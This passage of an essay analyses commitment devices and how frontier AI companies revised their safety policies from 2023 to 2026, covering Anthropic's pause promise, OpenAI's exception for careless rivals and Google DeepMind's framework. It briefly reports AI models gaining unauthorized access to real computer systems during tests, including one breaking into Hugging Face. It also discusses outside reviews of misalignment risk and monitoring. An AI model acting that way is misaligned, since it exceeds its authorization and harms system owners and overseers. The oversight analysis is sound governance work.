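Strict deadlines may even worsen performance. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment by Nicholas Burger and colleagues that paid people $95 for studying 75 hours in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to complete about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Hyndman and Bisin also found worse performance with deadlines in an earlier experiment of their own, where people could not submit anything after a deadline. They think people waited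 until a deadline was close and then found the task harder than they had expected. A more flexible schedule would have let them recover from that mistake.

### A floor with free choice above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how much freedom people should leave themselves when they expect both temptation and surprises. In their model, a person divides a sum of money between spending now (c) and saving (k). While planning, the person values the result as

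θU(c) + W(k)

Here U and W are the satisfaction from spending and saving, and θ (theta) is how badly the person needs money now. When the time comes to spend, temptation changes this to

θU(c) + βW(k)

The planner doesn't know θ, the level of need, in advance, and nobody else can observe it later. If an outsider could verify it, a contract could set the right amount of saving for each level, and temptation would do no harm. Since no one can, the planner has to decide which options to leave open.

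If the distribution of people's needs meets a certain condition, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave people free to choose above it. Free choice is useful because people with different needs should save different amounts. But temptation also makes people want to spend more than they need, and beyond a certain point even the worst emergency wouldn't justify the spending, so allowing it would only give in to temptation.

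A made-up example shows how the floor depends on temptation. Suppose a woman has $300 a month. In half of all months, spending and saving matter equally to her. In the other half, an emergency makes spending matter twice as much. If her satisfaction is logarithmic, meaning that a 1% increase in spending or saving adds the same satisfaction whatever the starting level, she divides her money in proportion to how much each matters. When she plans ahead, she wants to save $150 in ordinary months and $100 in emergencies. But her β is 0.5, so when the time comes to divide the money, savings count for only half as much as they did in her plan.

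| Situation | Saved in an ordinary month | Saved in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Her plan | $150 | $100 |
| No rule | $100 | $60 |
| Floor of $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Floor of $120 | $120 | $120 |

The best floor is $120. In both kinds of month, she would rather save less than that when the day comes, so she always saves exactly the minimum. The best single amount reflects how much spending matters on average, which is 1.5 times as much as saving.

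Now suppose she believes her β is 0.8. She expects to save $133 in ordinary months without a floor, so she thinks she needs one only for emergencies and sets it at $100. She then saves $100 every month. The lower floor still gives her about three quarters of the benefit of the best one, so this mistake is fairly mild. But a penalty that is too small can leave people worse off than no penalty.

She might prefer a rule that lets her save $100 instead of $150 in an emergency, with herself as the judge. If her β were 0.8, she would apply this rule honestly and carry out her plan exactly, but with a β of 0.5 she would declare an emergency every month. The exception works only if β is at least about 0.71. An overconfident person can therefore have a good reason to choose a rule with a loose exception, because it would be the best rule for the person she believes she is.

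In this example the floor leaves her no real freedom, because temptation is strong and there are only two levels of need. With a wide range of needs, people with small ones would choose to save more than the minimum. Amador and colleagues' condition for the floor to be best is that

F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ)

must not fall as θ rises, up to the level of need at which the floor starts to bind. F(θ) is the probability that a person's need is θ or less, and f(θ) is the corresponding density, or how common needs close to θ are. In practice, larger needs must not become rare too quickly. With a β of 0.5, a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 3% less common. If the condition fails, a better rule also forbids some choices above the floor.

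Amador and colleagues prove that stronger temptation calls for a higher floor. Their planner knows how strong the temptation will be, so a floor is too low only when a planner gets β wrong. The model also assumes a limit to how bad an emergency can be. Without one, complete freedom can be better than any floor if very large needs are common enough.

The theory applies even where no appetite or craving is involved. Amador and colleagues also use it for governments that want to spend more than citizens would like, with a spending cap in place of a savings floor. Halac and Yared extend it to governments whose economic troubles tend to persist. They note that fiscal rules can't specify the right policy for every event, so some discretion may be worth keeping.

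### Making exceptions slower or more expensive

A fixed minimum restriction is risky if it might be set at the wrong level, and people may abandon a rule that is too strict. HabitLab users who uninstalled it often complained that the interventions were harder or easier than they wanted. In an experiment with 1,108 users, Kovacs and colleagues found that users who were asked about difficulty on a quarter of visits were about 22% less likely to quit at any given time than those who were asked on every visit. Users who were never asked were about as likely to quit as those who were asked every time. A little control may help people stick with a commitment, but too many questions will annoy them.

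Users can keep some flexibility if a request to loosen a rule takes effect only after a waiting period. Present bias then has much less influence on the decision, because the costs and benefits of loosening are both in the future. Delay is less effective against a craving. The heroin patients in the buprenorphine study valued an extra dose more when they were craving, even though they would not receive it for five days. Asking users to confirm the request again at the end of the wait would let them withdraw it after they had calmed down, but it would also bring back present bias, because confirming would have an immediate reward.

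Waiting periods also work poorly in sudden emergencies. If the woman in the savings example had to apply a month ahead, the emergency would be over before she could use the money. Waiting periods are better suited to needs that people can foresee.

None of the experiments described so far compared a rule with a waiting period to the same rule without one. Kovacs and colleagues suggest something similar to a waiting period, asking users in advance how strict they want HabitLab to be in future, but only as an idea worth exploring.

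Charging for each exception lets people act immediately if they are willing to pay. Suppose the woman has to save $150 but can pay $17 to save only $100. With a β of 0.5, she would pay the fee in an emergency but not in an ordinary month. She is better off than with no rule, but worse off than with a floor of either $100 or $120, because she has to pay the fee in every emergency. If she underestimated the temptation, she might also set the fee too low and pay it every month.

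Fees can be worthwhile in other cases. Using the model by Amador and colleagues, Ambrus and Egorov show in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* that the best savings contract can include a penalty for early withdrawal. They point out that many people withdraw early from real accounts despite the penalties, and that an urgent need for cash is a major reason. The penalty is meant to let people withdraw when they really need the money, so these withdrawals don't mean that it has failed.

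Researchers have tested small fees for lateness, with mixed results. Deadlines with a $2 daily fee did not improve proofreading in Hyndman and Bisin's experiment. The pawnshop contract with a late fee reduced defaults, but it also introduced monthly installments, so the experiment can't show how much the fee contributed.

Requiring another person's consent could work better than either a delay or a fee, if that person can tell a real emergency from an excuse. The woman could then save $150 in ordinary months and $100 in emergencies, as she planned, without paying a fee. The closest example so far is the savings account in the Philippines, where the bank controlled the escape clause. Since nobody used the clause, the experiment doesn't show whether the bank's control made a difference.

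Requiring another person's consent to loosen a commitment is less useful if that person can't check the facts or is under the same pressure. A friend who isn't hungry can easily refuse to unlock the snack cupboard, but a company director who has to approve an exception to a safety policy may be as worried about falling behind a competitor as the executive who asks for it.

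## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In 2026 it dropped the promise, apparently without ever having had to pause. This is one of the clearest examples of how an AI company loosened its own rules, because Anthropic has published every version of its policy and Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why he led the rewrite.

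### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, according to its announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). The company promised to pause training or hold models back if it became able to build more powerful models before it had the required safeguards.

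The pause was therefore a penalty for being late with safeguards. But nobody outside Anthropic could penalize it for skipping the pause, so it risked only its reputation and the trust of people who had relied on the promise. Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had reached the next level. Like Coleridge with his porters, it could undo its own promise, although its board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors, and then vote for the change.

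The policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. METR proposed a broader escape clause in 2023 for all such policies, which Karnofsky reproduces. It would let a developer continue on these terms:

1. The developer believes that the risks from other companies' continued scaling are unacceptably high.
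2. It has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation.
3. It tells its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe.
4. It keeps working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer, including itself.

The admission in the third condition discourages use of the exception, because few companies would want to announce that their own products could cause a catastrophe. But the company decides whether the other conditions hold, which is a weakness, because a company that is afraid of losing a race can easily convince itself that its rivals are reckless.

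### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0, from October 15, 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made many of the details less specific. Anthropic removed a required sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold because it couldn't measure the margin reliably. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would previously have triggered stricter safeguards, but now triggered only more testing. Other changes made the policy stricter. For example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research and asked outside experts to comment on its assessments.

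Version 2.0 also had a wider exception. If another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception was close to METR's clause, and its condition was much easier to meet than the emergency required in the first version.

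On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had broken the letter of the policy's first version. For example, it had missed a three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days, and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them. Still, it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months. Its explanation that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests is plausible.

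Version 2.1, from March 31, 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. The change let Anthropic reach ASL-3 without having designed the tests for ASL-4.

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude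 Opus 4.

Anthropic calls this a minor revision. It argues that the main danger at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model add little to it. That may be right, but the timing is awkward. According to Karnofsky, some people had read the standard as covering technically sophisticated employees with authorized access. He thinks meeting that standard was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier one even without some of its most prominent security work. If the stricter reading was correct, Anthropic might have had to choose between delaying a model and breaking its promise.

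The May 2025 revision looks the most like present bias of all the revisions, because the company loosened a rule just before it became burdensome to follow. But people also tend to read the details of a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so a late correction can still be made in good faith.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. The parts of a commitment from the smoker's example show how much changed:

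| Part | September 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Have the required safeguards ready, or pause | Carry out the company's own plans and report on risks |
| Trigger | A model reaches the next safety level | A model crosses a capability threshold |
| Penalty | None from outside | None from outside |
| Discretion | Anthropic judges whether a model has reached the level | Anthropic also judges whether the benefits justify the risk |
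| Escape clause | An extreme emergency | Little to escape from, since a delay is required only in two situations |
| Amendment procedure | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

(California now has a law that holds AI companies to their published policies, but that penalty comes from the state rather than from the policy.)

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once models can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal or misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of its AI development and search them for problems, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish the results. This plan is mostly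 a list of tasks, and Anthropic could complete them all and still not have models as safe as its industry recommendation requires.

The change matters less for current dangers, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It also expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry for this threat.

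Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report covering its released models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

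A Risk Report needs review by outside experts only if it covers a model that can dramatically speed up research and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic had already tried this kind of review when it published METR's review alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report found a very low but not negligible risk that models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

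Two situations still require Anthropic to delay:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

This reverses METR's escape clause, which would have required a company to pause if it didn't know what its rivals were doing. Version 3.0 allows such a company to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the duty to delay may rarely apply. Version 3.0 does keep part of METR's clause, since Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

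### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company could still choose to pause when nothing in the policy required it. Version 3.2, later that month, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a team backed by experts. Now it must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team. That seems to require a more capable model, but the threshold now also covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, not just far worse ones.

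Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now disclose that it has cut material from a public Risk Report, but it has to show the full text to only 200 employees instead of all regular staff. The new version also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the overall rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

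Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold.

The threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, not on how much of it comes from AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back up to the old rate. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but this wouldn't put the model over the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. That is reasonable, but a company could then rely heavily on AI to do its research without reaching the threshold.

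### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for version 3.0 a month later. He is not a neutral source, because he works for the company and, as a commenter on his post pointed out, stands to gain from its success through his marriage. But he also criticizes his own earlier judgment, and some of what he says is awkward for Anthropic.

He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He hoped companies would work harder on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a published target, and that their practices would later become the basis for regulation. He thinks the first hope was borne out at ASL-3. To meet that standard, Anthropic built classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers about weapons, and many departments had to cooperate to get them running. He doubts this would have happened without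 the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

But people generally understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Anthropic's announcement cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

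Karnofsky says the old targets came from asking what would make the risk low, not what a company could achieve. In 2023 he already thought protection against state hackers was out of reach if powerful AI arrived soon. He assumed companies would object to targets they couldn't meet, or would eventually "figure something out". He didn't expect people to come to see the policy as a hard promise and make it so difficult to change. He now believes binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

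The unachievable targets also affected how Anthropic judged its models. If it decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

The models of self-chosen penalties leave out this problem. In those models, the gambler and the gym-goer can't dispute whether they gave in, so a bigger penalty makes them more likely to keep their promise. But Anthropic had to judge for itself whether the trigger had been reached, and a bigger penalty makes it more tempting to decide that it hasn't. The woman in the savings example who declares an emergency every month is in a similar position. An overly harsh rule can therefore be as ineffective as a weak one if whoever it binds also judges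 whether it applies.

Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He argues that a careful company would see that stopping alone does little good, while a careless one would abandon the promise as soon as keeping it hurt the company. He thinks it is better to admit this early than to scrap the policy at the last moment. He can imagine situations in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

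Karnofsky's argument is more convincing about the targets than about the pause. Anthropic could have set goals it could achieve, still promised to pause if it missed them, and asked outsiders to judge whether it had met them. Karnofsky objects that outside review is new, and that a company has little recourse against a reviewer who is unreasonable in public. He also expects performance reviews and embarrassment to be a strong enough incentive without the threat of a pause. That is possible, but Anthropic met its first Roadmap goals within six weeks, and one of them was only to launch some research projects, so its good record may reflect easy targets, as with the data-entry workers.

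### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, answered Karnofsky's post there. He writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold Anthropic to the thresholds. He calls version 3.0 a meaningful breaking of a promise, though he accepts that the text always allowed revisions. He compares Anthropic to a website that tells users it is committed to keeping their messages private, then changes its privacy policy and sends the messages to other companies.

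Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended these policies in 2023, replies that he was only explaining the text. He argues that the conditions for a pause were clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a different question. He adds that he had always said the approach depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made plans based on those promises.

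A legal reading favors Hubinger, but a commitment is supposed to let other people predict what a company will do. If employees presented the policy as binding, listeners who didn't think about the amendment rule made an understandable mistake.

Another reply argues that the pressure Karnofsky described, to understate danger because the truth would be expensive, is a reason to doubt a company's ability to govern itself. The critic objects that Anthropic responded by removing the consequence of admitting danger, which leaves it free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky answers that people in every organization feel this kind of pressure, and that a more flexible policy isn't necessarily more reckless.

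Williams and Freund at GovAI, a research center on AI governance, fell between these camps with a mixed assessment. That seems fair, since the rewrite dropped the promise to pause but added regular public reports.

### What happened to Anthropic's judgments afterwards

If Karnofsky is right that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgments, those judgments should have become franker once the threat was gone. There is some sign of this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers models that act against their developers' wishes where a lot is at stake. Anthropic also said it hadn't reached the threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than before.

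*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, adds that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Karnofsky uses the classifiers as his main example of the old policy's success, so the gap is a warning that even a promised safeguard may not work properly. But the public learned about the gap from one of the new reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he was wrong to be skeptical of such reports at first, because they include alarming voluntary disclosures.

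The frankness may have other causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and another during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. After incidents like these, a company might have raised its risk rating under any policy.

METR's reviews are a better test because they come from outside the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and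 less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the possibility that a model has harmful aims of its own. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

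The review is relevant to the old promise because models' limited ability is a safeguard that disappears as they improve. The 2023 policy was written for the point at which a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic may be approaching that point without a rule that would require it to pause.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the threshold for automated research. METR, which this time had access to extensive private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had decided they hadn't, even though crossing it no longer meant a pause. Avoiding a pause therefore can't be the only reason for Anthropic and an outside reviewer to disagree, and the difficulty of defining the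 threshold could explain much of the disagreement.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting evaluators such as METR work inside it almost like employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. The last point matters most for a commitment, because an evaluator that can see everything but has no power to intervene can make a broken promise more embarrassing but can't prevent it.

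According to Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards, to improve safety after a series of incidents. The slowdown bears on Karnofsky's doubt that companies will slow down alone, but it doesn't refute him, because his claim was about significant slowdowns that a policy like this brings about. Still, companies may be more willing to slow down after a visible accident than he expected, at least when a leading rival does the same.

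### Three readings of the record

#### Overconfidence in 2023

The people behind the first policy were too optimistic about some things. Anthropic had hoped that by the time it reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help. According to Habryka, employees also insisted they could protect their models from state hackers and dismissed his warnings that they couldn't. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits the targets Anthropic set.

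Restraint bias would mean, more specifically, that Anthropic overrated its willingness to stop, not just its ability to build safeguards or the government's willingness to act. As with John's savers, a broken promise doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their self-control. The best evidence for restraint bias is Habryka's report that employees said they were ready to pause if they couldn't reach the required security. The evidence against it is that the policy had exceptions and an amendment rule from the start, and that Karnofsky, who had helped invent such policies, never wanted a company to stop alone.

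Both could be true, because a company can include people who believe in a promise and people who don't. One person who replied to Karnofsky guessed that Karnofsky wanted the policy to threaten a pause because the threat would get people to work on safeguards, even though he didn't think Anthropic should carry it out. If so, a bold promise isn't a sign that its author was overconfident, though it may still mislead colleagues who believe it.

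#### A sound correction

The timing of version 3.0 supports this reading better than that of the May 2025 change. Karnofsky began arguing for version 3.0 a year in advance, and Anthropic adopted it before any model had crossed the thresholds that worried him. Present bias should have little effect on a decision whose benefits and drawbacks are both still in the future.

But Karnofsky says the old policy was already distorting the company's work every day. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had also written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its latest model had crossed a lower threshold for automated research. And Anthropic could have corrected the unachievable targets without removing the pause from the achievable ones.

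#### Rivals and missing regulation

Anthropic's own explanation is mostly about competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. It says this hadn't happened yet but looked likely. The two remaining duties to delay fit this explanation because both depend on what competitors are doing. The 2024 exception shows that the concern wasn't new.

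Karnofsky says that the lack of regulation was already well known by 2026 and that the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws. He also denies that every company in the race would gladly stop if the others did, because he thinks some would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He notes that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed, and believes they are all honest. They may well have supported the rewrite for different reasons.

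The documents support competition and correction more than restraint bias as explanations of version 3.0. Restraint bias is still possible, because the documents record Anthropic's decisions but not what its leaders had expected of themselves.

#### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful evidence would be any private forecasts from 2023 in which Anthropic's leaders estimated how likely they were to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Researchers could compare those estimates with what happened, as they did with payday borrowers. High estimates would point to overconfidence, but if they depended on rivals also pausing, they would support the explanation based on competition. Low estimates would suggest that the leaders knew the promise was weak.

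A blind test could check Karnofsky's claim about distorted judgments. Outside experts would receive the evidence Anthropic had about its models in 2025, without learning which answer would have triggered a pause. If they found many more models over the thresholds than Anthropic did, the old rule was probably distorting its judgment. If they agreed with Anthropic, there would be less reason to think that Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause.

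If competition was the main reason Anthropic dropped its pause, the company should be willing to accept a binding one once its rivals face the same rule. If it still resisted, competition would look more like an excuse. Another warning sign would be a series of changes that each come shortly before a rule starts to constrain the company. The May 2025 revision is one such change, and the repeated changes to the threshold for automated research may be others, since crossing it can make outside review compulsory. But Anthropic also gave the trust more power over those reviews in April 2026, which a company trying to avoid them would have had little reason to do.

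## Exceptions in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

Anthropic now has to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow their own requirements to change in response to competitors' behavior. OpenAI has a separate, conditional exception for this, while Google DeepMind considers competitors' behavior in its ordinary risk assessment.

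### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

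The exception applies if another developer builds or releases a system at either threshold without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
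2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" does, and shares information to support this.

The reasoning behind the exception is partly sound, because filters on OpenAI's model will stop few attackers if anyone can already use an unprotected model to plan an attack. But the first condition gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose a rival's model has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 10%, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. That increase looks minor next to 10%, but it would have raised the original 1% risk by half. If six companies each add half a point by the same reasoning, the total risk rises by three points. A fixed limit on the added risk would help, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

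OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the exception. In its ordinary review of whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to stay ahead of the rival there or announce that it has lowered a requirement. It does promise to publish any context that was decisive in releasing a model, though it may summarize or redact that context. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards quietly would probably prefer the ordinary review to the exception.

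### Google DeepMind and other companies' models

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Other developers' actions can affect its safeguards in several ways.

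Before releasing a model that people could misuse, Google considers what other public models can do and how strong their safeguards are. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

Google also recommends a level of security against theft for each capability level. It can accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for example because that security would "match or exceed" what others apply to similar models. It may also lower the recommendation if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

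Google recommends the second-highest of RAND's five security levels for models that could do the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost, and adds that the whole field must adopt this level. It explains that some protections do society little good unless every relevant company has them. This is reasonable in the case of theft, because a thief who can't get Google's model may steal a similar one elsewhere.

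Not every assessment depends on what rivals do. When Google assesses safeguards on the use of models that could automate AI research, it does not list other companies' models as a factor. This makes sense, since a rival's poorly safeguarded model doesn't make Google's own easier to control.

Google's rule, which lets it match a rival's security, is slightly weaker than OpenAI's, which requires it to do better. If Google recommended Level 3 security but the least protected model of similar ability had Level 2, Google could justify Level 2, while a rule like OpenAI's would require more. Two companies with such rules can't keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, because each can only lower its own in response to the other, but one careless newcomer can lower the standard for both.

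### Who decides, and what it costs

| | OpenAI's exception | Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it applies | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision. | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| On what evidence | Rigorous confirmation that the rival's system is dangerous and less protected, plus OpenAI's own estimate of the added risk | Google's own assessment of other models and their safeguards |
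| What the company must disclose | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still better than the rival's | Nothing specific to this allowance |
| What invoking it costs | Publicity, and the expense of staying ahead of the rival | Nothing stated |

Neither company needs an outsider's consent to make an exception. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the safety group and can act without it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Google's arrangements are harder to judge. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, describes the April version as an improvement overall but its new governance section as thin, and notes the reliance on internal judgment.

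The evidence can also be vague. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that speeds up progress fivefold for several months, so that an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes about four weeks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define such an advance precisely and certifies the result itself. The critic would prefer an independent body to call a halt once models have an even chance of completing tasks that take people two months. A clearer threshold would make the exception harder to abuse, because OpenAI has to judge whether a rival has crossed the same threshold.

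OpenAI's public acknowledgment would be much easier to make than the admission in METR's 2023 clause that a developer's own scaling is no longer safe. OpenAI would announce that it had relaxed a safeguard and that this made no meaningful difference to the risk. Google doesn't have to announce anything. It aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but a company that takes rivals' models into account may conclude that its own adds too little risk to report.

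Google weighs rivals along with many other factors, so they could influence its decision without a separate step that outsiders would notice. It is unclear whether this has ever happened. OpenAI's exception should leave a public record, and the release of its Astra model in September 2026 was an obvious time to look for one.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports the explanation of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Astra was not involved, but it soon raised a separate problem:

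- On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, and pauses any work on Astra that did not yet meet them.
- On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also put its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework.
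- On August 28, it restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.
- On September 3, it released the model.

The framework had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework, and as possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the framework does not account for the whole delay.

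OpenAI also did less than "halt further development" suggests, since work on Astra that met the new controls could continue. OpenAI could argue that on August 7 it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. That defense is fairly weak because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document about its legal obligations, had described treating a model as over a threshold when the company could not rule this out.

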